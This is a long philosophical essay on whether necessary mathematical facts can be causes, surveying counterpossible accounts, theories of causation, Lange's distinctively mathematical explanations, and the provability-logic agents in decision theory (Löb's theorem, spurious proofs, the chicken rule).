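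Each choice also leads to further choices. If 678 × 7 were 4728, the natural explanation would be that 8 × 7 is 38 instead of 56. But the second partial product includes 70 × 80. If 7 × 8 were also 38, that partial product would fall by 1800, and the final answer would be 667368 instead of the 669168 we supposed. To get 669168, we have to suppose that 8 × 7 is 38 while 7 × 8 is still 56, so the order in which we multiply two numbers would change the result.

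If we keep all the rest of arithmetic, we can derive anything. The product is then both 669186 and 669168, so those two numbers are equal. Subtracting 669168 from both sides gives 18 = 0, and dividing by 18 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by any number shows that it equals 0 too. Every calculator would then show every number, and an empty box would contain a million dollars. Classical logic allows a shorter route, since a statement and its denial together imply every other statement.

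In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) object that arguments like this keep too many of the actual facts. Their example is John, who wore a green jacket to a photo shoot. If we supposed that he had worn a blue jacket but kept the fact that the jacket he wore was green, we would conclude that green would have been blue. Nobody reasons like that, because supposing that he wore a blue jacket means no longer assuming that he wore the green one. In the same way, someone who supposes that a sum had come out differently shouldn't go on assuming that it came out as it did.

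### Altering one fact at a time

Baron and colleagues propose a procedure for such suppositions. First, they fix a correspondence between some part of mathematics and some physical system. Then they alter one mathematical fact and keep as much of the rest as possible. If a contradiction results, they give up a little more, repeating this until no contradiction remains. Finally, they let the physical system change in whatever way preserves the correspondence.

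The main example comes from the philosopher Alan Baker, who introduced it in 2005. North American periodical cicadas have life cycles of 13 or 17 years. Ecological constraints keep the length between 12 and 18 years, and the usual explanation for why it is 13 or 17 assumes that the cicadas once had predators with regular life cycles. Cicadas that emerged every 14 years could meet predators with cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years at every emergence. For cicadas that emerged every 13 years, this would be true only of predators with cycles of 1 or 13 years, because 13 is prime. So the fact that 13 is prime seems to help explain the length of some cicadas' life cycles.

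Baron and colleagues ask whether these cicadas would still have 13-year cycles if 13 also had the factors 2 and 6. They replace multiplication with an operation they call multiplication*, which gives the same results except that 2 and 6 make 13 instead of 12. Years still correspond to numbers, so a 13-year period would divide evenly into two-year or six-year stretches. Cicadas with a 13-year cycle would then meet predators with two-year and six-year cycles and lose their advantage, so that cycle would not have evolved.

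The procedure doesn't make every such sentence true. If 13 had the factors 19 and 23 instead, the cicadas would keep their 13-year cycle, because no predators in the area live that long. If 12 had the extra factors 5 and 7, a 12-year cycle would be even worse than it is, and nothing would change for cicadas with a 13-year cycle.

Baron and colleagues also draw the explanation as a causal graph, with mathematical facts and facts about insects as nodes of the same kind. One node represents the fact that 13 and 17 share no factors with 2 or 3, and arrows lead to it from the primeness of each number. They set that node to false, in effect applying Pearl's do-operator to a necessary truth, and this changes the facts about cicadas further along the graph. *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2020) extends the approach to cases where one mathematical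 fact explains another. A graph of logical facts would also need arrows of this kind.

### How much does the procedure decide?

The obvious objection is that the answers depend on choices the procedure leaves to us. If there is more than one way to give up as little mathematics as possible, Baron and colleagues tell us to pick whichever interests us. In *Counter countermathematical explanations* (2021), Kasirzadeh argues against attempts like theirs to extend the counterfactual theory of causal explanation to mathematics.

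Another worry is that the contradictions never quite go away. If we change only the product of 678 and 987, we can still derive the actual product, 669186, by multiplying 678 by 986 and adding 678. Baron and colleagues accept that such conflicts may go on forever, but reply that we tolerate the same thing in ordinary cases. When we ask what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown a rock at a bottle, we remove the conflicts near the question and ignore the others, without rewriting her whole life to explain why she didn't throw it.

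This seems reasonable for Suzy, since someone who doubts the answer can watch what happens to bottles when nobody throws rocks at them. We have no such check for mathematics, as Baron and colleagues acknowledge. They assume that the sentence about the cicadas is true and work out what we would have to keep fixed to get that result, but they don't claim to show that keeping those things fixed is right.

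The choice of which correspondence to keep matters just as much. Numbers correspond to many physical things. If altered arithmetic changed all of them at once, gravity might weaken with distance according to a different power, galaxies might never form, and there would be no cicadas. So Baron and colleagues keep only the correspondence between numbers and the years in the cicadas' life cycle, and let the others fail.

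We can apply this procedure to the two calculators by taking a version of multiplication that differs from the real one only in giving 669168 as the product of 678 and 987. If we keep the correspondence between arithmetic and both machines, both screens show 669168. If we keep it only for the machine in Mongolia, the screen on Neptune still shows 669186. The first choice means drawing an arrow from the product to each screen, and the second means drawing only the arrow to the screen in Mongolia. We can use the procedure to work out what follows from the arrows, but not to decide where to put them.

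Even for a single machine, the answer can depend on how finely we describe it. Suppose the calculator in Mongolia uses long multiplication and the one on Neptune looks up the answer in a stored table. If we match only the keystrokes and the final display with arithmetic, both show the supposed product, 669168. But the Mongolian machine also stores 4746, 54240 and 610200 and adds them, and our supposition doesn't change those numbers or their sum. If we match its inner steps with arithmetic too, it should show the true product, 669186, while the machine on Neptune shows 669168. The two calculators would then disagree, even though the logical node was meant to ensure that they agreed.

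### Changing the meaning instead of the fact

A sceptic might say that multiplication* is a different operation, so nobody has supposed anything impossible about multiplication. Kocurek and Jerzak defend a view like this about logic in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*. Their starting example is the word "planet", which astronomers redefined in 2006 in a way that excluded Pluto, partly because several other bodies were so similar to it. "If Pluto were a planet, many other objects would be planets too" is false if it means that a change in Pluto's orbit would affect theirs, but true if it means that a definition loose enough to include Pluto would include them. Kocurek and Jerzak call the second reading counterconventional because it supposes different conventions about words, not a change in the things the words describe.

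Kocurek and Jerzak think that supposing different laws of logic makes sense only on the counterconventional reading, where we imagine words having different meanings. Take the Liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If it were both true and not true, would the moon be made of green cheese? Most people would say no. But if we add that "and" and "not" have their classical meanings, it is hard to deny that the answer is yes, because on those meanings everything follows from a contradiction. So anyone who imagines a contradiction with limited effects has given "not" another meaning without saying so. The argument is mainly about logical words, though they suggest that it extends to other counterfactuals with impossible antecedents.

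Readings that change only what a term means don't help an agent choose. If we change only what "×" means, calculators still show 669186, just as Pluto stays where it is when astronomers redefine "planet". Similarly, an agent who reinterprets "what my function returns" doesn't move the money, so she learns nothing about which option pays better.

Baron and colleagues raise a further problem for anyone who thinks that supposing a mathematical falsehood only ever changes what the words mean. Mathematicians can suppose that the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, is true, and they can suppose that it is false. One of these is impossible, but nobody knows which, and it would be strange if they were talking about the hypothesis in one case and about something else in the other. The agent is in the same position before she decides, since she doesn't yet know which output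 is impossible.

A mixed reading does better. Kocurek and Jerzak point out that some suppositions change both the words and the world, as in "If Pluto were a planet, astronomers would be overwhelmed by the number of planets". We could likewise suppose that "×" stood for the altered operation and that manufacturers had built their calculators to match. Both screens would then show 669168, and this is possible. Similarly, an agent could suppose that every system which in fact computes her decision function had computed a different one, which returns "both". She would no longer need impossible worlds or altered arithmetic. But she would have to say which systems change along with her, and conventions about words don't settle whether that includes a predictor with a rough model of her, or a stranger who merely thinks a lot like her.

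These conditionals can also be read as claims only about what someone knows. Kocurek gives the example of a detective who has narrowed the suspects to Jones and Smith, and then finds that Smith was abroad. Asked why she brought both in, she says, "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith". That is true as a report of her earlier evidence, although Smith couldn't have done it. The philosopher Barbara Vetter holds that counterpossibles can be false on this reading but are all true otherwise. For someone who has heard that the product is either 669186 or 669168, "If it weren't the first, it would be the second" is true in the detective's sense. An agent can compare her outputs in this sense too, but she will be comparing them as pieces of news, which leads back to the advice to avoid chewing gum that the arrows were supposed to correct.

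## Can a necessary fact be a cause at all?

Suppose both screens would show 669168 if 678 × 987 were 669168. That alone wouldn't make the product a cause of what they show. If a triangle's sides weren't all equal, its angles wouldn't all be equal either, but nobody thinks the sides cause the angles. To tell whether a dependence is causal, we need an account of causation, and the main accounts treat necessary facts very differently.

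### Passing something on

Process theories of causation require a physical connection between a cause and its effect. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, quotes Wesley Salmon's view that to understand why things happen, "we need to see how they are produced by these mechanisms". Phil Dowe later made the connection more exact by proposing that objects interact causally when they meet and exchange a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum. A rock breaks a window because it gives momentum to the glass.

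The engineer's explanation of the calculator fits this account, because energy passes from the battery through the circuits to the display. The product of 678 and 987 never comes into contact with anything and has no energy to exchange, so on this account it can't be a cause.

This is the simplest argument against the metaphysical reading, which says that arithmetic produces the display much as rain wets a pavement. It isn't decisive, because process theories also exclude causes that most people accept. If a gardener stays at home and her plants die of thirst, her neglect seems to have killed them, even though nothing passed from her to the plants. Anyone who counts neglect as a cause needs a different reason to exclude the product. An obvious one is that the product could not have been different, whereas the gardener could have watered her plants.

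### Everything depends on what can't be otherwise

David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. Suppose we apply this to facts as well as events. Let C be the fact that 678 × 987 is 669186, and let E be any event that has happened, such as the fall of Rome.

1. C causes E if E would not have happened had C been false.
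2. C is necessary, so there is no possible world where it is false.
3. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, every conditional with an impossible "if" part is true.
4. So E would not have happened had C been false.
5. So C causes E.

The same steps work for any necessary fact and any event. By that reasoning, the product caused the fall of Rome, and the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 causes the calculator's display just as much as the product does.

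The theory does better on whether physical events cause mathematical facts. If pressing a key caused a mathematical fact, that fact would have been false had nobody pressed the key. But the fact also holds in possible worlds where nobody presses the key, so no event causes a mathematical fact. The theory does, however, make any two mathematical facts causes of each other, because both are necessary. A causal graph drawn by this rule would have to connect every logical node to every other node.

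Lewis avoided these results by allowing only distinct events to be causes and effects. An event happens at some place and time, and it might not have happened. The restriction is also useful outside mathematics. A pianist who hadn't played the first half of a sonata wouldn't have played the whole sonata, but playing the first half doesn't cause playing the whole, because the first is part of the second. Still, Lewis excludes mathematical facts by stipulating what sort of thing a cause can be, and a defender of logical causality can fairly ask why facts don't qualify.

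The paper *Causation* takes causes to be facts and excludes necessary truths in a different way. In its analysis, C causes E if C is needed for some set of conditions to guarantee E under the laws of nature, and if C and E are independent, meaning that the laws allow each to be true or false whether or not the other is true. When Suzy breaks a window with a rock, her throw is a cause and the song of a bird on the other side of the planet isn't, because the conditions that broke the window would have broken it without the bird.

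Necessary truths are "needed" for everything, by the same vacuous reasoning as before. They also fail the independence requirement, since a fact about a product can't be false, whatever a screen shows. *Causation* also denies that oxygen causes fires, on the ground that no fire could burn without it. We might therefore treat the fact about the product as a background condition, like oxygen.

That compromise doesn't give a defender of logical causality what she wants. *Causation* counts two propositions as one if they are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Mathematical truths are true in all possible worlds, so on this view there is only one mathematical truth, and "678 × 987 is 669186" is the same proposition as "2 + 2 = 4". Someone who draws an arrow from the product to the screen means that this particular truth affects what the screen shows and most others don't.

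She could instead give up the claim that all counterpossibles are true and allow impossible worlds, as Sara Bernstein does in a theory Kocurek describes. Suppose someone had offered an award to the first person to square the circle. Hobbes tried and failed, and his failure seems to be part of the reason the award went unclaimed. His critic John Wallis didn't square the circle either, but he never tried, and we wouldn't say that his failure was part of the reason. On Bernstein's theory, the cases differ because some impossible world where Hobbes succeeds is reasonably close to ours, while no world where Wallis succeeds is close.

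Hobbes's failure to square the circle looks like a necessary fact that is also a cause, since nobody can do it. But we can instead explain the unclaimed award by the contingent fact that Hobbes never gave the judges an argument that satisfied them, which he might have done by fooling them. If we do the same for the calculator, we replace the product with the state of the circuits, which gives us the engineer's explanation again.

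### A variable with only one value

James Woodward's interventionist theory, from 2003, is closer to the causal graphs that decision theorists use. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. As Dickson (2021), in *Mathematical Causation*, sets out, an intervention has to meet four conditions:

- It causes X to have a certain value.
- It overrides X's usual causes.
- It affects Y only by way of X.
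- It is independent of anything else that affects Y by another route.

An experimenter who hoses a pavement to see whether rain follows meets all four conditions. But nothing can cause 678 × 987 to be 669168 instead of 669186, so there are no interventions on the product. Halpern's *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* (2025) addresses the same problem. Mathematical facts are true in every causal model, so on the standard approach they can't be part of an explanation. The paper uses impossible worlds to allow them to be.

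The product of whatever two numbers someone types can vary, but changing it by typing different numbers doesn't show that it causes what appears on the screen. The keystrokes also affect the screen through the circuits, so the test doesn't isolate any effect of the product. Similarly, lowering the air pressure doesn't show that barometers cause storms, because air pressure affects the barometer and the weather separately. A defender might say that the route through the circuits and the route through the product are the same route under two descriptions, but then the product isn't a cause in addition to the circuits.

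Dickson thinks that mathematical facts can pass Woodward's test, and compares them to a tree that falls into a river. The river runs down channel B until the tree blocks it, and then takes channel A. The tree causes this by making the other route impossible. Similarly, a mother who has 23 strawberries and three children can't divide them all equally without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. If the tree hadn't fallen, the water would have run down B, and if 23 had been divisible by 3, the mother would have shared the strawberries equally. Dickson concludes that both relations are causal, and that the necessity of the mathematical fact is "merely a difference in degree rather than kind".

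The comparison is weaker than it looks. Dickson suggests that we could build a scale model of the river and see what the water does without the tree. Nobody can build a scale model in which 23 is divisible by 3, so our only evidence about the strawberries is the graph we drew. If that graph has an arrow from the mathematical fact, the interventions we imagine will show an effect because we drew the arrow.

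Dickson also claims that a calculator would have been able to divide 23 by 3 if 23 had been divisible by 3, and suggests in a footnote that we might add "and had mathematicians known this fact". The addition is a reply to people who think that mathematical truths make no difference to what mathematicians do. But adding it concedes most of their point, because if engineers believed that 23 was divisible by 3 and built a calculator to match, it would display a whole number whether or not they were right.

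### Do numbers do anything?

Many philosophers would consider these tests unnecessary, because they hold that numbers are abstract objects and that abstract objects don't cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in Metaphysics* gives a standard definition of abstract objects that includes being non-causal. But we can still ask whether the things mathematicians study fit that definition.

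*Abstract Objects, Causal Efficacy, and Causal Exclusion* (2018) notes that philosophers rarely give arguments for the claim that abstract objects cause nothing, and it offers one from parsimony. If concrete things are enough to cause everything that happens, we have no reason to suppose that abstract things cause anything. We hear a symphony because an orchestra makes the air vibrate, and the symphony as an abstract work adds nothing to the vibrations. Likewise, the calculator's circuits fully account for what it displays.

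This argument doesn't imply that circuits cause nothing. Particles account for everything that circuits do, but a circuit is made of particles, so what it does isn't something extra that the particles leave undone. The product isn't made of anything in the calculator, so it can't be a cause in the same way. The argument therefore seems a good one against the metaphysical reading.

If abstract objects are inert, however, it is hard to see how anyone could know about them. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this problem in 1973. We know about Jupiter because light from it reaches our eyes, but nothing reaches us from the number 669186. A calculator doesn't solve the problem, because we can learn a product from its screen only because its designers already knew how to multiply and could check that the circuits did so too. But if the product caused the display, and the display caused our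 belief, we would have an answer to Benacerraf. This is one of Dickson's reasons for wanting mathematical facts to be causes.

Benjamin Callard gave a bolder answer in 2007, arguing that mathematical objects could act directly on our brains. Park's *Can Mathematical Objects Be Causally Efficacious?* (2018) sets out the argument. People object that a number can't touch a brain, but we can make sense of one physical object affecting another at a distance, so causes don't have to touch their effects. They also object that, by Newton's third law, nothing can give energy to a brain without being affected in return. Callard replies that Newton's law is an empirical discovery and could have been false. He sees no contradiction in an unchanging object that gives out energy and receives none.

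Park replies that this establishes too little, because we actually have mathematical knowledge and a mere possibility can't explain something actual. Nobody would accept that an apple fell because gravity could exist. Park also asks why numbers should affect brains but not rocks, trees or other numbers.

Believers in logical causality can answer that last question better than Callard can. They think that a product affects whatever computes it, and that rocks don't compute products. Many of them also accept that mathematical facts affect one another. But Park's point about actuality is harder for them to avoid, because a calculator is easier to check than a brain. If the product gave energy to the circuits, an engineer could find that slightly more energy came out as heat and light than left the battery, which nobody expects.

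A number might matter causally without involving energy. Montero (2022), in *Mathematical platonism and the causal relevance of abstracta*, also responds to the puzzle about knowledge, and aims to allow for abstract objects to be causally relevant. McGinn, in *An Audacious Solution to the Mind-Math Problem*, proposes a broader notion of causation that includes logical entailment. Broadening the notion makes it easier for a number to be a cause, but we then learn less about the calculator from being told that a number is one. We need an account of how something could be relevant to an effect without producing it.

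### Ensuring a result without producing it

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave such an account in 1990. Suppose a sealed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular molecule caused the crack by hitting the glass hard enough to break a bond. The water's temperature didn't hit the glass, but it made it almost certain that some molecule would hit hard enough, so the temperature is relevant to the crack. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, because a computer program also ensures that certain things will happen, while the machine's physical states bring them about. Lange reports that they likewise hold that a substance's solubility causally explains why it dissolved, though many philosophers doubt that solubility itself brings anything about.

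We can explain the calculator's display in this way by saying that the machine multiplies and that someone typed 678 × 987. Any machine that multiplies correctly will display 669186 when given these numbers, whether it uses voltages or gears. This doesn't make multiplying an additional force on the circuits. But separate physical accounts of the machines in Mongolia and on Neptune would leave out the fact that both machines multiply these numbers, so they wouldn't explain why the displays match.

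This supports the explanatory reading, on which arithmetic explains the display without producing it. It is less clear that it supports a causal arrow from the product to the display. The contingent fact that the machine multiplies ensures the result. The product can't ensure it alone, since the product is the same when the calculator is broken. It determines only *which* digits a multiplying machine will show. In an ordinary causal graph, the equation relating the screen to the keys and the wiring would include that information, so we wouldn't need a separate node for it.

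### Strawberries and bridges

Lange gives mathematical facts a larger role, but thinks the explanations they provide aren't causal. In his example of the 23 strawberries, describing how the mother dealt them out and had two left over might suggest that a better method would have succeeded. No method would work, even if the laws of nature were different. On Lange's account, a "distinctively mathematical" explanation shows that a result was more inevitable than any causal law could make it.

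Another of his examples is the city of Königsberg, where nobody ever managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. A walker who enters an area of land by one bridge must leave it by another, so she uses its bridges in pairs, except in the areas where she starts and finishes. The walk is therefore possible only if at most two areas have an odd number of bridges. When Leonhard Euler considered the problem in 1735, Königsberg had four areas, one with five bridges and three with three, so the walk was impossible.

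Not every explanation that needs mathematics is like this. To explain the strength of the electric field near a long charged wire, a physicist adds up the contributions from every part of the wire, and the sum involves an integral whose value is 2. She needs the integral, but the result also depends on the law that relates charge to force, which could have been different.

The calculator can fall on either side of this line, depending on what we ask. If we ask why a certain piece of electronics lit up certain segments, the answer depends on the laws of electricity, and the case resembles the wire. If we ask why a machine that correctly multiplies 678 by 987 shows 669186, those laws no longer matter, because no such machine could show anything else. Lange allows this, since he lets the question take for granted some facts about the arrangement, such as the number of strawberries. But the more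 we build into the question, the less is left to explain, and asking why a correct calculator shows the correct answer is nearly trivial. (Lange narrows the question about the cicadas in a similar way. Arithmetic explains why prime cycles help them avoid predators, but not why they have such cycles.)

Some critics think that the arithmetic only describes a physical fact. If we lay out 23 strawberries in rows of three, we get seven rows and two left over, and perhaps this explains the mother's failure. This explanation works well for one pile of strawberries, but it has more trouble explaining why everyone with 23 of anything fails in the same way. The same kind of generality made the two calculators puzzling. The dispute bears on whether numbers exist, because some philosophers appeal to mathematical explanations to support platonism, as Knowles notes in *Platonic Relations and Mathematical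 Explanations*.

### Running the explanation backwards

Craver and Povich (2017) object in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* that explanations have a direction and that mathematics doesn't supply one. They model this objection on an old example about a flagpole. Given the angle of the sun, we can calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the shadow, but only the height explains the shadow.

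They then reverse Lange's examples. Suppose Mary has shared her strawberries equally among three children. It follows that she didn't start with 23, because 23 isn't divisible by 3, but the equal sharing doesn't explain why she didn't start with 23. Similarly, if Marta has walked through a town and crossed every bridge exactly once, either none or two of its areas have an odd number of bridges. Her walk doesn't explain this layout, which resulted from what the town's officials decided to build.

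We can do the same with the calculator. If a working calculator shows 669168, it follows that nobody has just typed 678 × 987, but the display doesn't explain what anyone typed. Only one direction is explanatory because the keys affect the screen but not vice versa. The arithmetic is the same in both directions, so it can't account for the difference. Craver and Povich conclude that Lange's examples get part of their explanatory force from natural facts, such as facts about causes.

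This reversal swaps the keystrokes and the display but uses the product as a premise both times. The objection therefore suggests that there may be no causation between the product and the display, rather than that the display causes the product. On this view, the product limits which keystrokes and displays can occur together, and such a limit has no causal direction.

According to *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020), Lange replies that the physical facts play different roles in the two directions. Having 23 strawberries is part of the task we ask about when we ask why the mother failed, but sharing strawberries equally isn't part of what we ask about when we ask why Mary didn't have 23. Craver and Povich had already considered a reply of this kind, and say that we can reword the reversed examples to match, for instance by asking why Mary, who shared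 her strawberries equally among three children, didn't have 23. The sharing is now part of the question, but the indivisibility of 23 by three still seems the wrong answer.

Lange can insist that mentioning a fact in a question doesn't make it part of the task. But he then needs a way to tell which facts are part of the task without relying on prior knowledge of what explains what. In the calculator case, we already have that knowledge because we know how keys and screens work.

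### An arrow in someone's beliefs

Most of these arguments don't affect the representational reading. Process theories, Lewis's restriction to events, the argument from parsimony and Callard's reply to Benacerraf concern whether mathematics can produce a physical event. Program explanation, Lange's account and the reversed examples concern whether it can explain one. A reasoner who draws a node for the product to organise her beliefs hasn't claimed that mathematics does either, so she can accept that numbers cause nothing and still correctly predict that the two screens will match.

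Woodward's theory does bear on her graph, at least if she wants to use the graph to make decisions. For prediction, it doesn't matter that the product has only one possible value, because she doesn't yet know what it is. But an FDT agent also has to suppose that she sets the output of her decision function, and it is doubtful whether anything she does counts as an intervention on that output. An intervention overrides whatever normally settles a variable, as an experimenter overrides the weather by hosing a pavement, but the agent's deliberation is the process that normally computes her function's output.

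A CDT agent also deliberates without overriding the causes of her own choice. But an experimenter could set her act for her, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, whereas nobody could set the output of a mathematical function.

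## Can provable implication stand in for causation?

Nobody can set the output of a mathematical function, but anyone who has a program's source code can try to prove what follows if the program returns a certain output. Some decision theorists have tried replacing the intervention with such a proof. They say an outcome depends on an action if we can prove "If the agent takes this action, that outcome occurs". Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts as cousin_it, gives the simplest version in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. The post is dated 2017 on the forum, but readers were discussing it in November 2014. He credits the underlying ideas to Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Vladimir Nesov and himself.

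Slepnev starts with statements about whole numbers, where ordinary causation doesn't apply. It makes no sense, for example, to say that 1 + 1 = 2 causes 2 + 2 = 4. Provable implication can't stand in for causation here, because every theorem provably implies every other. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is enough to prove "If 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 2 = 4", and a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 is enough to prove the converse. Slepnev needs a more selective relation, which he gets from sentences that refer to their own consequences.

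### Sentences about proofs

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If we give every sentence and every proof a code number, "There is a proof of P" becomes a statement about whole numbers, so arithmetic can prove things about its own proofs. In provability logic, □P stands for this statement, and P → Q is a very weak kind of "if P, then Q" that is false only when P is true and Q is false.

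By Löb's theorem (1955), if arithmetic proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), then it proves P.

Arithmetic can prove □P → P only for those P that it can prove anyway. An article in *Inference* explains why this is surprising. If arithmetic proves only truths, then □P → P is true for every P, so one might expect arithmetic to prove all these sentences. Löb was answering the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked whether a sentence that means "I am provable" is provable. It is, because if H is equivalent to □H, then arithmetic proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

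The theorem also limits what arithmetic can prove about itself. Let P be "0 = 1". Since P is false, □P → P means that arithmetic doesn't prove 0 = 1, or in other words that arithmetic is consistent. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic could prove this only if it could prove 0 = 1. So if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

### An action that depends on its own consequences

In Slepnev's simplest model, the agent is a single sentence, A. If A is true, the agent acts, and if A is false, it doesn't. Another sentence, B, stands for the outcome the agent wants. The rule is:

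A ↔ □(A → B)

The agent acts (A) exactly when arithmetic proves that its acting implies the outcome (B). A refers to itself through code numbers, and B may also refer to A. Slepnev works through four cases.

- **B is a plain truth, such as 0 = 0.** Everything implies a truth, so arithmetic proves A → B, and A is true.
- **B is a plain falsehood, such as 0 = 1.** A → B then amounts to "not A", so A is true exactly when arithmetic proves "not A". If arithmetic did prove "not A", it could check that proof and conclude that A is true. It would then have proved both A and "not A", so it would be inconsistent. Conversely, if it is inconsistent, it proves everything, including "not A". So A is equivalent to "Arithmetic is inconsistent".
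- **B is A.** Arithmetic proves "If A, then A", so A is true, and therefore B is too.
- **B is "not A".** "If A, then not A" again amounts to "not A", so A is again equivalent to "Arithmetic is inconsistent".

Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, A is false in the second and fourth cases. But arithmetic can't prove that A is false, because it would then have proved its own consistency.

| Outcome B | A is equivalent to | Does the agent act? | Does B occur? |
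|---|---|---|---|
| a plain truth | a plain truth | yes | yes |
| a plain falsehood | "Arithmetic is inconsistent" | no | no |
| A | a plain truth | yes | yes |
| not A | "Arithmetic is inconsistent" | no | yes |

B occurs in every case where it could. In the last row, the agent gets what it wants by doing nothing. Slepnev calls this the basic idea of logical causality. Both A and B are fixed sentences about numbers, with no variable to adjust. B depends on A only in that A contains B's code number and is true or false according to what follows from it. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea that an agent can determine an outcome without changing it.

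### Choosing between several actions

When there are more options, the agent lists every sentence of the form "If I take action a, the outcome is o" that is provable in arithmetic. It then takes the action with the best outcome on the list, breaking ties by a fixed order. If the list is empty, it takes a default action.

For example, suppose an agent controls two switches and wants to light a lamp, which lights only if the first switch is on and the second is off. Arithmetic proves that this setting lights the lamp. If the agent chose a different setting because of a proof that it would light the lamp, the lamp would stay dark, and arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Assuming arithmetic proves only truths, the agent must therefore choose the right setting.

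Slepnev's earlier post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) applies the same method to Newcomb's problem. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is Dai's theory and a close relative of functional decision theory.) The world in the post is a short program that runs the agent's program twice, once to fill the boxes and once to pay out. The world's program is enough to prove in arithmetic that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

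Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that if some part of the world depends on the agent's algorithm, the proof of the implication will identify that part. So nobody has to draw an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, or say where the predictor's copy of the agent is. This is an advantage over logical graphs, in which people place the arrows by judgement.

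They illustrate the method with a case of blackmail. A researcher has the source code of a rich trading agent. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is sure that the agent will pay. The agent starts with the best outcome, losing nothing, and looks for an action that provably leads to it. It chooses to refuse, because refusing provably leads to that outcome, whereas the researcher would have foreseen payment and released the virus. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, and the researcher, knowing this in advance, would release it.

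### Taking five dollars instead of ten

This method relies on →, which is too weak. If an agent takes only one box, the statement "If I take both boxes, I get ten million dollars" is true simply because the agent doesn't take both. An action the agent doesn't take implies every outcome. Decision theorists call these implications spurious because they have nothing to do with what the action would bring about.

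Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how much damage they can do. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. Its program has three steps:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y".
2. If the search finds one in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

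This can go wrong, even though nobody would expect a proof that the smaller bill is worth more. Let P be the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

1. Suppose that P is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is also true, because its "if" part is false.
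3. So if P is provable, P is true. Arithmetic can prove this by following steps 1 and 2 in the source code, so it proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking it would yield nothing, but that implication is true only because the agent turns down the $10. Searching for longer doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

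No matching argument leads this agent to the $10, because finding a proof can only make it take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that accepts a proof in favour of either bill and tries short proofs first. It takes the $10 in this simple world, where the genuine proof is very short. But the genuine proof gets longer if the world is harder to predict, while the spurious one stays about the same length.

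Slepnev explains why in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), where he credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. Suppose the world has to do a long calculation before it pays out the larger sum. A genuine proof that the agent would get this sum must work through the calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it by relying on the fact that the agent never takes the action that earns the sum. Slepnev also describes an agent that gets its proofs from a separate search program, which looks only for proofs in favour of the worse action. The agent checks each proof and finds no error, but it still gets 5 instead of 10, so insisting on valid arguments isn't enough.

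Löb's theorem doesn't apply to every agent that searches for proofs. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) points out that the argument needs a step from "A proof exists" to "The agent will find this proof before it finds a different one". That step requires arithmetic to be able to prove enough about the order in which the agent searches. An agent that knows its own search procedure well is therefore more likely to make this mistake.

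### Doing whatever one provably won't do

Nesov proposed a remedy called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing outcomes, the agent checks whether arithmetic proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately.

To see why this helps, suppose that arithmetic proved "If I take the $10, I get nothing". It also proves "If I take the $10, I get $10" from the world's program. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take it. But then the new rule makes the agent take the $10 at once, so arithmetic has proved a falsehood. This can't happen as long as arithmetic proves only truths, so each action has one provable outcome and the agent correctly takes the $10.

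The rule prevents arithmetic from proving which action the agent will reject. We can still work out that it will reject the $5, because we assume that arithmetic proves only truths, an assumption arithmetic can't prove about itself. The agent is still deterministic, but its determinism is, in Slepnev's phrase, "just out of the formal system's reach".

One drawback of the rule is that the agent needs a halting oracle to be sure that no proof exists. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop, which no computer program can do in general. Benson-Tilsen also objects that the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge, and wonders whether it would delete the rule if it could rewrite its own code.

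He nevertheless proves that a certain simple class of agents needs something like it. These agents go through the possible outcomes of each action in a fixed order and accept the first one they can prove. The only order that guarantees the best result starts with the best imaginable outcome for every action. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because if arithmetic proved that the agent wouldn't take some action, it would also prove that the action led to the best imaginable outcome, and the agent would then have reason to take it.

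### Why the remaining spurious proofs are harmless

Slepnev's later rule for several actions doesn't include Nesov's check, but Abram Demski noted in the comments that it has a similar check built in. The agent looks for the *best* provable outcome, so any action it provably won't take becomes very attractive.

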